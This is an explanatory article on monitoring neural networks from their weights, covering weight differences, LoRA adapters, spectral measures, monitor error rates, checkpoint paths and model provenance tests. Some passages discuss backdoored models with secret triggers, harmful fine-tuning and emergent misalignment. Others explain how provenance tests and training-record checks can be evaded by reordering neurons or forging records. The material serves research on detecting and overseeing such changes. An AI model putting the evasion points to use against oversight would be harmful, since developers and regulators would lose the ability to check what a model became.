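# Monitoring Neural Networks from Their Weights During Training and Fine-Tuning

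## What a weight monitor is and what it measures

Weight monitoring means examining a neural network's weights, rather than its outputs, to see how training has changed it. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it applies to the input in these calculations. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs on a large set of examples come closer to the desired ones.

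Some developers keep training a model after its release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with its model Composer. Cursor collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions, turned the users' reactions into a reward signal, and used that signal to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. It could release a new version as often as every five hours. It tested each version before release in case it was worse than the old one "in unexpected ways". For Tab, another of its models, Cursor estimated that rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A later Composer model has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so nobody can make sense of the changes between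 two versions by comparing them number by number.

After every such update, someone has to decide whether the model needs its full set of tests again. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for makers of medical AI, recommends a strict policy in which developers treat any modification as a new version and apply the original assessment measures again. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that a robust estimate of a retrained model's safety can take a great deal of computation, because it requires several rounds of training as well as generating and judging answers.

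Other rules make the duty depend on how much has changed. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the framework of one AI developer that promised to re-evaluate its models before "major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities" but gave no specifics on frequency. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers describe changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. In each case, someone still has to judge whether an update is substantial, major or within the plan.

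Schürholt and Borth (2020), in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, noted that loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and accuracy do not necessarily reveal a newly learned bias. Comparing the weight files before and after training is little help either, because every weight may change in a single epoch (one pass over the training data). Schürholt and Borth proposed using the weights themselves to trigger testing. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, write that loss reveals little about emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that testing a model's answers before an update cannot guarantee its behaviour afterwards.

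### From weights to weight differences

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list of numbers it receives by such matrices and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights change only with training, so a monitor that reads only weights can work on a stored file, but one that reads activations has to run the model on an input.

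Weight space has one dimension for each weight in a network, and each point in it is one possible setting of all the weights. If a network had only two weights, each setting could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the same idea extends to a network with a trillion weights and a trillion dimensions. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment of training, so it is one point in weight space, and a run that saves many checkpoints produces a sequence of points.

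Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, ΔW. If a weight was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.47 after, its entry in ΔW is −0.03.

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, and each resulting version is then as large as the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

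W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. B starts as all zeros, so the update is zero when training begins. The language model GPT-3 has square matrices with 12,288 rows. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix adjusts about 151 million weights, while B and A together hold 98,304 when r = 4. When Hu and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

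That small file is a LoRA adapter. Its owner can keep it separate, which lets one server hold many adapters for the same base model, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes. Or the owner can add BA to W₀ and store the sum as one ordinary set of weights.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a single definition of the weight difference for full fine-tuning and LoRA. For full fine-tuning, it is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. For LoRA, it is BA multiplied by a fixed scaling factor from the training settings, and omitting the factor gives the wrong update size. A LoRA adapter already is the weight difference, up to that factor, while someone checking a full set of weights also needs a trusted copy of the base model to subtract.

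### Size, shape and direction

A weight difference ΔW acts on activations just as the original matrix does. If a layer receives the activation a, the fine-tuned layer's output minus the base layer's output is ΔW·a (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). We can therefore study how the layer has changed by looking at what ΔW does to the activations that reach it.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for this. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

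ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u, and a nonnegative singular value σ. Applying a piece to an activation means measuring how far the activation points along v, multiplying that by σ, and adding that amount of u to the output. By convention the largest singular value comes first, so u₁ is the most prominent direction in which the layer's output has changed.

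A 2×2 matrix could receive either of two updates, each with zeros off the diagonal. The first has 4 and 3 on its diagonal and turns the activation (x, y) into (4x, 3y). The second has 5 and 0 on its diagonal and turns (x, y) into (5x, 0). The singular values of each update are its diagonal entries.

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values (*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, 2020). The updates with diagonals (4, 3) and (5, 0) have the same Frobenius norm, since √(16 + 9) = √25 = 5.

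The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, distinguishes them. It is 25/16, or about 1.56, for (4, 3) and 25/25 = 1 for (5, 0). The update (5, 0) acts on only one direction, so it doesn't change the output for an activation of the form (0, y), whereas (4, 3) changes the output for every nonzero activation.

A few more updates show what each measure picks up.

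| Update | Effect on (x, y) | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (4, 3) | (4x, 3y) | 4, 3 | 5 | 1.56 |
| Diagonal (5, 0) | (5x, 0) | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Diagonal (8, 6) | (8x, 6y) | 8, 6 | 10 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 in all four places | (2.5x + 2.5y, 2.5x + 2.5y) | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Diagonal (0, 5) | (0, 5y) | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 |

Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles the norm but does not change the stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, list this invariance to scale among the measure's advantages. They also show that the stable rank of a non-zero matrix lies between 1 and its ordinary rank, the number of singular values above zero, and that it reflects how fast the singular values fall. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank is at most 4/3, even for a matrix with thousands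 of singular values. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 therefore can never have a stable rank above 8, whatever it has learned, so a difference between its stable rank and that of a fully fine-tuned model may reflect only the training method.

Every weight has changed in the matrix with 2.5 in all four places, yet the matrix still acts along a single direction, so counting changed weights can't replace the SVD.

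Size and shape don't show which parts of the activation a matrix acts on. The diagonal matrices with entries (5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same norm and stable rank but act on different halves of the activation, so telling them apart requires looking at their singular vectors. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) groups adapter measurements into magnitude, shape and direction. The direction measurements are cosine similarities between an adapter's singular vectors and those of a reference adapter, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

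### Three questions about an update

Any difference between two weight files shows that the model has changed, so a developer wants to know how far the weights have moved and whether that is more than usual. Even a good measure of distance does not measure a change in behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) gives the standard counterexample. Swapping two neurons (single computing units) within a hidden layer, and making the matching swap in the next layer, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. If one neuron's weights were all 9 and the other's all 1, each of those weights would change by 8 while every output stayed the same. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap neurons this neatly, but a large distance alone is weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

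Paul distinguishes detecting that something changed from identifying which training objective changed it. Bao and colleagues use "objective" to mean the behaviour that the training examples teach, such as complying with harmful requests, refusing them, or solving mathematics problems. One common way to identify the objective is to fine-tune models on known objectives and look for what their weight differences have in common. A monitor built this way can recognise only the kinds of change that its makers included.

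Users and regulators care most about what the model will now do, but this is the hardest thing to determine from weights alone. The model may have learned only part of the trainer's objective, or something broader. Its behaviour also depends on the input. For example, a model with a backdoor acts normally almost all the time and shows its hidden behaviour only when the input contains a secret trigger. A behavioural evaluation directly tests what the model does by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. A prediction from weights has to agree with such evaluations before people can trust it. Weight monitors also don't cover the parts of an AI system outside the weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a system's retained memory, tool policies and workflows can alter its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

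### Three uses

Sometimes a weight monitor checks a finished file once, before anyone runs it. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) considers a defender who must decide whether a third party's published adapter contains a backdoor, with no training data, no knowledge of the trigger and no record of the model running. Ordinary testing is weak here because the defender would have to guess the trigger. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) deals with adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. Screening their weights requires no prompts or generated images, so nobody has to create or handle such material to find the adapters.

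A developer who controls the training run is in a better position, because they have the base model and can compare the weights at every checkpoint with it or with the previous checkpoint. They can look for a sudden change in direction or an unusually large step, and run a behavioural evaluation when they find one instead of at every checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues propose using their own monitor this way, as a lightweight trigger for more demanding tests, although it uses activations rather than weights.

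Weights can also determine what to watch while the model runs. Zhong and Raghunathan take the SVD of the weight difference, keep its main directions, and then measure how strongly the activations from each new input point along them. An input with an unusual value gets a flag. Here the weights supply the list of directions, and the monitoring itself happens in the activations, so the model has to be running. (Other ways of monitoring, such as tests and production metrics, need no weights at all.)

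A case means something different in each of these uses. It is a whole adapter for a platform that checks uploads, a checkpoint for a developer, and a single input for a running service. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for a platform with a few hundred uploads but a serious nuisance for a service with millions of inputs a day.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor scores each update from 0 to 10, and its operator already knows which of nine updates are harmful. The four harmful updates score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and the five harmless ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The operator sets the threshold at 5, so any higher score raises an alarm.

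The monitor then misses one of the four harmful updates, the one with a score of 3, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful updates it misses, is 25%. It also flags one of the five harmless updates, the one with a score of 7, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless updates it flags, is 20%. With a lower threshold of 2.5, the monitor would catch all four harmful updates, but it would also flag the harmless update with a score of 4, doubling the false positive rate to 40%.

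Since both rates change with the threshold, researchers often report a figure that does not depend on it. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Four harmful and five harmless updates make 20 pairs. The harmful scores of 9 and 8 are each higher than all five harmless scores, 6 is higher than four of them, and 3 is higher than three. The harmful update therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUC of 0.85.

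An AUC of 0 means that every harmful case scores below every harmless one. Paul stresses that this is perfect discrimination with the labels inverted, not a lack of signal. But if the operator does not know about the inversion, the alarm will pass the harmful updates and stop the harmless ones.

The calibration set is the collection of labelled models, or of ordinary inputs, that the operator uses to set the monitor's threshold or normal range. The example has nine updates, which is far too few, since the false negative rate would change by 25 percentage points if the score of one harmful update fell on the other side of the threshold. A larger set helps only if its cases resemble those the monitor will be used on later, including in base model and fine-tuning method.

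## Tracking checkpoints as a path through weight space

Successive checkpoints form a path through weight space, and a monitor can measure the distance between them and the direction of the path. In their 2020 study, Schürholt and Borth first asked whether such paths are orderly enough that they could take unlabelled checkpoints and work out which run each came from and in what order the run had saved them.

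### Sorting the checkpoints of 500 training runs

Schürholt and Borth trained two tiny networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, after shrinking the images to 14 by 14 pixels. One, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, had 1,376 weights. The other, a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, had 2,160. They ran each network 250 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch.

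Single-linkage clustering sorted the checkpoints into groups. The algorithm starts with each checkpoint in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest pair of members until 250 groups remain. This suits a path because a new checkpoint only has to be close to the end of the path, even if it is far from the beginning. Purity, the share of a group's checkpoints that come from its most common run, was 1.0 for both networks in the full weight space, so no group mixed checkpoints from different runs.

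Putting the checkpoints in order was harder. Schürholt and Borth sorted each group by distance, since a network usually takes large steps early in training and smaller ones as it settles. This put about 69% of the epoch-to-epoch steps in the right order for the convolutional networks but only 36% for the perceptrons, which were still taking sizeable steps at the end. They suggested that either the perceptrons had not finished learning or their weights kept fluctuating without affecting the networks' behavior.

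They then repeated the sorting after compressing the checkpoints with SVD, which here keeps only the directions along which the checkpoints vary most.

| Dimensions kept | Convolutional: purity | Convolutional: steps in order | Perceptron: purity | Perceptron: steps in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 69.3% | 1.0 | 35.7% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 73.2% | 1.0 | 33.9% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 67.5% | 1.0 | 30.3% |
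| 10 | 0.896 | 56.8% | 1.0 | 22.7% |
| 5 | 0.465 | 47.1% | 0.843 | 17.7% |

Fifty numbers per checkpoint were enough to tell the runs apart and largely preserved the order of the checkpoints. A developer could therefore track a run without keeping every checkpoint in full, although finding the directions to keep by SVD first requires a collection of checkpoints.

The runs stay apart largely because weight space has so many dimensions. Suppose each weight starts as an independent random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The squared distance between two starting points is the sum of the squared differences between their weights, and with many weights this sum varies little relative to its size. With 1,376 weights, the distance is about 52s, give or take s, so hardly any pair starts much closer together than the rest. With only two weights, it would be about 1.8s, give or take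 0.9s, and some pairs would start almost on top of each other. Training is also unlikely to bring two runs together by accident, because a random direction in 1,376 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the line between them. Schürholt and Borth did find almost constant distances between their groups, and each run stayed fairly close to where it had started.

The perfect purity is less impressive because the random starting points account for most of the separation. The study did not include fine-tuning runs from a single base model, which all start at the same point. Its distances also don't account for equivalent weight settings, such as two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons.

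### Measuring a step and a turn

Three made-up checkpoints of a network with two layers, each with two weights, are enough to show the main measurements.

| Checkpoint | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4 | 3, 2 |
| B | 8, 4 | 4, 4 |
| C | 9, 6 | 2, 4 |

The step length is the straight-line distance between two successive checkpoints. From A to B, the four weights change by 2, 0, 1 and 2, so the step length is √(4 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 3. From B to C, they change by 1, 2, −2 and 0, so the step length is again 3.

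A step of 3 is a much larger relative change for a layer of small weights than for a layer of large ones, so it helps to compare each layer's change with its size. *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum of the absolute changes in a layer's weights by the sum of its absolute weights before the step. From A to B, layer 1 changes by 2/10 = 20% and layer 2 by 3/5 = 60%. From B to C, both layers change by 25% (3/12 and 2/8).

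The turning angle compares the directions of two successive steps, s₁ and s₂:

cos θ = (s₁ · s₂) / (‖s₁‖ ‖s₂‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the matching changes, (2 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (1 × −2) + (2 × 0) = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90°. An angle of 0° would mean the path had continued straight, and 180° would mean it had reversed. Both steps have length 3, so a plot of step lengths would not show the turn.

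A rougher measure of how much the path winds is its total length divided by the distance between its ends. This ratio is 1 for a straight path. The path from A to C is 6 long and its ends are √18, or about 4.24, apart, so its ratio is about 1.41.

Normal readings vary from layer to layer. Agrawal and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on four datasets and found that later layers generally changed more, in relative terms, than early ones. On the easier datasets, the last layers often changed less than the middle ones. For the network as a whole, practitioners have long used a simple rule based on the ratio of update size to weight size. The experts consulted for *DeepTracker* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2018) expected this ratio to be around 0.001, and took a higher ratio as a sign that the learning rate, which scales each update, was probably too high. That rule applies to single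 updates, and the step between two checkpoints may combine thousands of them, so 0.001 would be a poor alarm threshold for changes between checkpoints.

### Bends and changes in the training data

Schürholt and Borth suspected that a change in the training data would show up as a bend in the path or a change in step length. They did not test this, since all their networks were trained on the same set of digits throughout. Their evidence that paths are normally smooth came mostly from two-dimensional plots designed to keep neighbouring checkpoints together, and the perceptron's paths looked rougher than the convolutional network's.

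Ordinary training produces many sharp bends. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the weight changes in successive epochs during a standard 90-epoch run of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25.6 million weights. The training data stayed the same throughout, but soon after training began the angle passed 90°, which means each epoch partly undid the one before. The angle fell below 90° after the scheduled cuts in the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60.

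A single weight shows how this can happen. If the error for a weight w is w²/2, each update subtracts the learning rate times w. With a learning rate of 1.5, a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25, overshooting the best value, 0, and reversing direction every time. With a learning rate of 0.5, it moves from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 without reversing. A large network can bounce back and forth along steep directions while moving steadily along the others. Schürholt and Borth had attributed the smoothness of their paths to momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. But in ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues found larger angles with momentum than without it, and even larger ones when they combined it with weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

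*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) supports the same conclusion for individual weights. It measured how often a weight's latest change had the same sign as its change over the next five checkpoints, using 30 combinations of network and training method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Agreement quickly fell until weights reversed direction more often than they continued, and the results depended on both the architecture and the training recipe. A normal range from one recipe may therefore be wrong for another.

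Even a very small change to the weights can put a training run on a different path. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by changing language models' weights by a nominal 0.00001 during pre-training. After a change at step 2,000, the update 200 steps later differed from that of the undisturbed run by 96% of its size. After the same change at step 4,000, the difference was only 4%. The study also found that sensitive checkpoints cannot be identified from their weights alone.

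A bend can come from the learning rate, the training method or almost nothing, but some large changes in what a model is learning still stand out. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of teaching mathematics to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The usual way has two stages. The model first imitates worked solutions, then practises on problems and receives rewards for correct answers. In a low-dimensional projection, its path turned sharply where the second stage began. Its turns added up to 368.75° and its length-to-distance ratio was 1.22, compared with 58.20° and 1.02 for a method that used a single training objective throughout. A developer would already know about the change of stage. That change also replaced the objective and the examples together, so the result doesn't show what a change of data alone would do.

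*STABLE* (2026), which presents a method for training one model on a long series of tasks, comes closer to isolating a change of data. In a run with 100 image tasks, the model's distance from a stored copy of its weights rose sharply in the first epochs after a switch to a new task. But the method stores a new copy at every switch, so the distance starts from zero and has to rise. A fair test would also need to measure the distance from copies stored at moments when the task did not change.

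Gogulapati (2026) made such a comparison in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, and the result was negative. Gogulapati trained 15 small networks on pictures of clothing. Five received correct labels, five received labels shuffled once at the start, and five received labels reshuffled every epoch. A classifier then predicted each network's group from its first five epochs. One version used persistent homology, which describes the clusters and loops that a cloud of points, in this case the neurons' weights, forms at different scales. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a version using simpler measurements such as loss, gradient size, weight norm and step length, and 33.3% for guessing. The two versions differed by only one network out of 15, so the result doesn't show that either is better. The shape of the cloud also didn't change detectably faster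 when the labels kept changing. The experiment was very small, and the labels were shuffled from the first epoch, so no run showed a network before and after the shuffling began.

The most encouraging result comes from physics. In *Adiabatic Fine-Tuning of Neural Quantum States Enables Detection of Phase Transitions*, Hernandes, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to represent the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum spins, which behave like tiny magnets. They changed a physical setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field, in small steps, starting each new network from the finished weights of the previous one. At a known critical value of the setting, the chain switches from one kind of order to another. The weights' value along their first principal component, the direction in which the finished networks differed most, reached a minimum at that critical value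 in both systems studied.

Here the path through weight space revealed a change in the problem. However, the chains had only 8 and 12 spins, and the physicists knew in advance where the transitions were. They also computed the principal component from the whole sweep, which someone watching an unfinished run could not do. Their method relies on each network inheriting its neighbour's weights, as successive updates of a deployed model do, so the idea may carry over. Testing this would require changing the data partway through some runs, leaving it alone in otherwise identical runs, and counting the detected changes and false alarms. Until then, a bend in the path is a reason to check the training log for a change of learning rate or stage, and to test the model if neither explains the bend.

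### Forecasting where a run will end

If a path has a steady direction, it should be possible to predict its next point. The simplest method repeats the last step. *Leap+Verify* (2026), a proposal for speeding up training by skipping ahead, writes this as

predicted W(t + K) = W(t) + (K/Δ) × (W(t) − W(t − Δ))

where Δ is the number of updates between the last two checkpoints and K is the number to skip. For the made-up network with K = Δ, the forecast from A and B is layer 1 at 10, 4 and layer 2 at 5, 6. The real checkpoint C is √18, or about 4.24, away from this forecast but only 3 away from B. After a right-angle turn, then, assuming no movement at all would have been the better guess. *Leap+Verify* deals with this risk by measuring the predicted network's loss on held-out data and returning to normal training if the forecast is poor.

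Predicting a run's final performance is easier than predicting its weights, because performance is a single number. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) used nine collections of image networks with recorded checkpoints. They trained predictors on completed runs and applied them to other runs from the same collection. Some predictors used only the history of accuracy and loss, some used summary statistics of the weights, such as their mean, variance and range, and some used both. At regular intervals, the procedure ranked the runs by predicted final accuracy and stopped the lowest-ranked ones.

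In the six collections of convolutional networks, the forecasts hardly mattered, because keeping the runs with the best current accuracy ended about half a percentage point below the best model available. The other three collections, of ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers, were more varied, and the most accurate run early in training was often not the most accurate at the end.

| Basis for ranking the runs | Final accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share of the best models kept |
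|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.43 | 11% |
| Forecast from accuracy and loss history | 0.51 | 20% |
| Forecast from weight statistics | 0.18 | 67% |
| Forecast from both | 0.17 | 72% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy is available without looking at the weights. The weights help much more with keeping the best group of models together, but Städeli and colleagues point out a possible shortcut: the networks in some collections differed mainly in width, which weight statistics may partly reveal. In one such collection, the weight-based forecast identified the best models almost perfectly. Comparing it with a predictor given the width directly would show how much the weights add, but the study did not include one.

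These forecasts could save a developer computing time, and a run that falls well short of its forecast might be worth inspecting. But they predict accuracy, which a developer can measure anyway, and the study gives no evidence that the same predictors would detect a newly learned bias or a backdoor.

### Working out which model came from which

A model's path can also be evidence of whether it was fine-tuned from another model. A fine-tuned model starts at its base model's weights and usually stays near them, while a model trained from scratch starts somewhere else. Schürholt and Borth expected fine-tuned models to appear as branches off the main path, but had no fine-tuned models to test this on.

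Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data. Their test relies on a neuron's position within a layer being arbitrary. Random initialisation and the usual training algorithms treat all positions alike, so shuffling the neurons within a layer gives a model that training was equally likely to produce.

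The test makes 99 reshuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar the original and each copy are to the second model. If the two models are independent, the original should be no more similar to the second model than its copies are. If the original is the most similar of the 100, the p-value, the chance of a result this extreme between independent models, is 0.01. A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether the paired neurons are in the same positions. It combines the results from all layers and can reach far smaller p-values.

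Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a language model from Meta. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. They worked even for Llemma, which had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2-70B. As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset from different random starts, and the tests did not flag them as related. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed from it more in its predictions than some unrelated models did.

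Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic tests by reordering its neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test around two matrices in each layer whose neurons must be in the same order for the layer to work. Unlike the basic tests, it doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but it withstood both reordering neurons and retraining individual layers from scratch. It also works between models of different sizes, and it identified which layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

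If the suspect model's weights are secret, its outputs can still provide some evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that use the order of the training text for the original developer's model. These tests require either a very large number of tokens from the suspect model or retraining several language models.

A test of independence doesn't show which model is the parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are related, but neither comes from the other. Distances narrow the possibilities. If A, B and C from the example were three finished models, A and C would each be 3 away from B and 4.24 from each other, so the shortest tree would connect both of them to B. But the distances would be the same whether the family started with A, B or C, so identifying the parent requires other information. In their 2024 work on recovering whole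 family trees of models, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used the weights' most extreme values, which tend to change in a consistent direction as training continues.

### Verifying a claimed training run

Stored checkpoints can also support a developer's account of how a model was trained. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly to settle disputes over ownership. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the training settings and the data used for each update. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, usually those where the weights changed most. It repeats the training from the start of each interval and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next stored checkpoint. It has to allow a small distance because different processors round numbers differently.

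Proof-of-training-data, which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, is closer to monitoring. It checks whether the developer trained on exactly the data it declared. Repeating the whole run would answer this but would take as much compute as the original training, so their verifier also relies on the tendency of language models to remember recently seen text better than other text. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data listed just before it in the training record, the record is probably false. Later researchers found ways to forge some training records with less compute than honest training takes, so passing the check is evidence of an honest run but not proof.

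A training run can be repeated exactly when the experimenter controls everything. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) first trained its networks without saving any weights. It recorded only the loss, a few other figures and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight does. It later retrained each network from its seed, saved selected checkpoints, and stopped the run if a fingerprint did not match. A developer could commit to a training run in advance in the same way, without handing over any weights.

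Large language models are harder to check this way, because a run spread over many processors may not repeat exactly. If rounding errors behave like the disturbances in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, a tolerance strict enough to catch a false record at step 4,000 would reject an honest developer's run at step 2,000. Checking shorter stretches of training leaves less time for errors to grow, but the developer has to store more checkpoints.

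## Reading the norms and spectrum of a single checkpoint

Someone who downloads a published model often gets one set of weights and no earlier version, so they can't measure how far or in what direction the weights moved. They can still measure the norm of each matrix and the spread of its singular values, and compare both with those of other models or random matrices.

### Weight norms and unstable training

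A matrix's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an activation. If the spectral norm is 5, an activation of length 1 produces an output of length at most 5. This limits how much a disturbance can grow as it passes through the network, which is why *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) treats controlling the spectral norm as crucial for stable training.

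A matrix can have a dangerously large spectral norm even when its overall size is unremarkable. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, studied failed training runs of a language model with 5 million weights and found two changes before training collapsed. The stable rank of the weight matrices fell rapidly, and neighbouring layers became increasingly aligned, so that each layer amplified the directions the previous one had amplified. They proved that the two changes together make gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight, grow exponentially with the number of layers.

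The spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. A matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10 and a stable rank of 25 has a spectral norm of 2. If the stable rank falls to 4 while the Frobenius norm stays at 10, the spectral norm rises to 5. Ten such layers, if perfectly aligned, could then amplify a signal about 10 million times (5¹⁰) instead of about 1,000 times (2¹⁰), and a log of Frobenius norms would not reveal the change.

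Ren and colleagues also built a training method that periodically restores the stable rank. It prevented these failures in models of up to 3 billion weights and added less than 7% to the computation. This result is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the failures stopped. Their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than Cursor's later Composer model.

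Large norms can also be ordinary. Without weight decay, norms tend to grow throughout pre-training, even as the relative sizes of the singular values settle, according to *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026). Small norms can be a problem too. Many networks normalise their activations (rescale them to a standard size), so shrinking the weights just before that step barely changes the output. Weight decay can therefore keep shrinking those weights and gradually make training less stable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger weight decay led to more frequent loss spikes, or sudden jumps in error, in language models across five normalisation schemes.

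Two networks can compute the same function but have very different norms. In a two-layer network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this to show that norm-based measures can take arbitrarily large or small values for the same function. A norm from a single file therefore means little unless the operator knows what is normal for that architecture and training recipe. Measures based on ratios between singular values, such as stable rank, don't change under this rescaling.

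### Fitting a power law to a layer

The best-known method of this kind comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Regularisation is anything that stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Martin and Mahoney argue that training itself regularises a network, and that this leaves a few unusually large singular values in each layer, known as a heavy tail. They call this theory heavy-tailed self-regularisation. The open-source tool WeightWatcher takes the measurements without any data.

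For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, the tool first forms the correlation matrix

X = WᵀW / N

and computes its M eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If the entries of W were independent random numbers with variance s², nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix would lie between s²(1 − √(M/N))² and s²(1 + √(M/N))². This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix with s² = 1, the range is 0 to 4. Trained layers usually have eigenvalues well above the random range.

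WeightWatcher then fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the density of eigenvalues at λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter when α = 2 and to a sixteenth when α = 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

The calculation is easiest to follow with the Hill estimator, a simple formula that Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, use for the purpose:

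α = 1 + k / [ln(λ₁/λ_min) + … + ln(λₖ/λ_min)]

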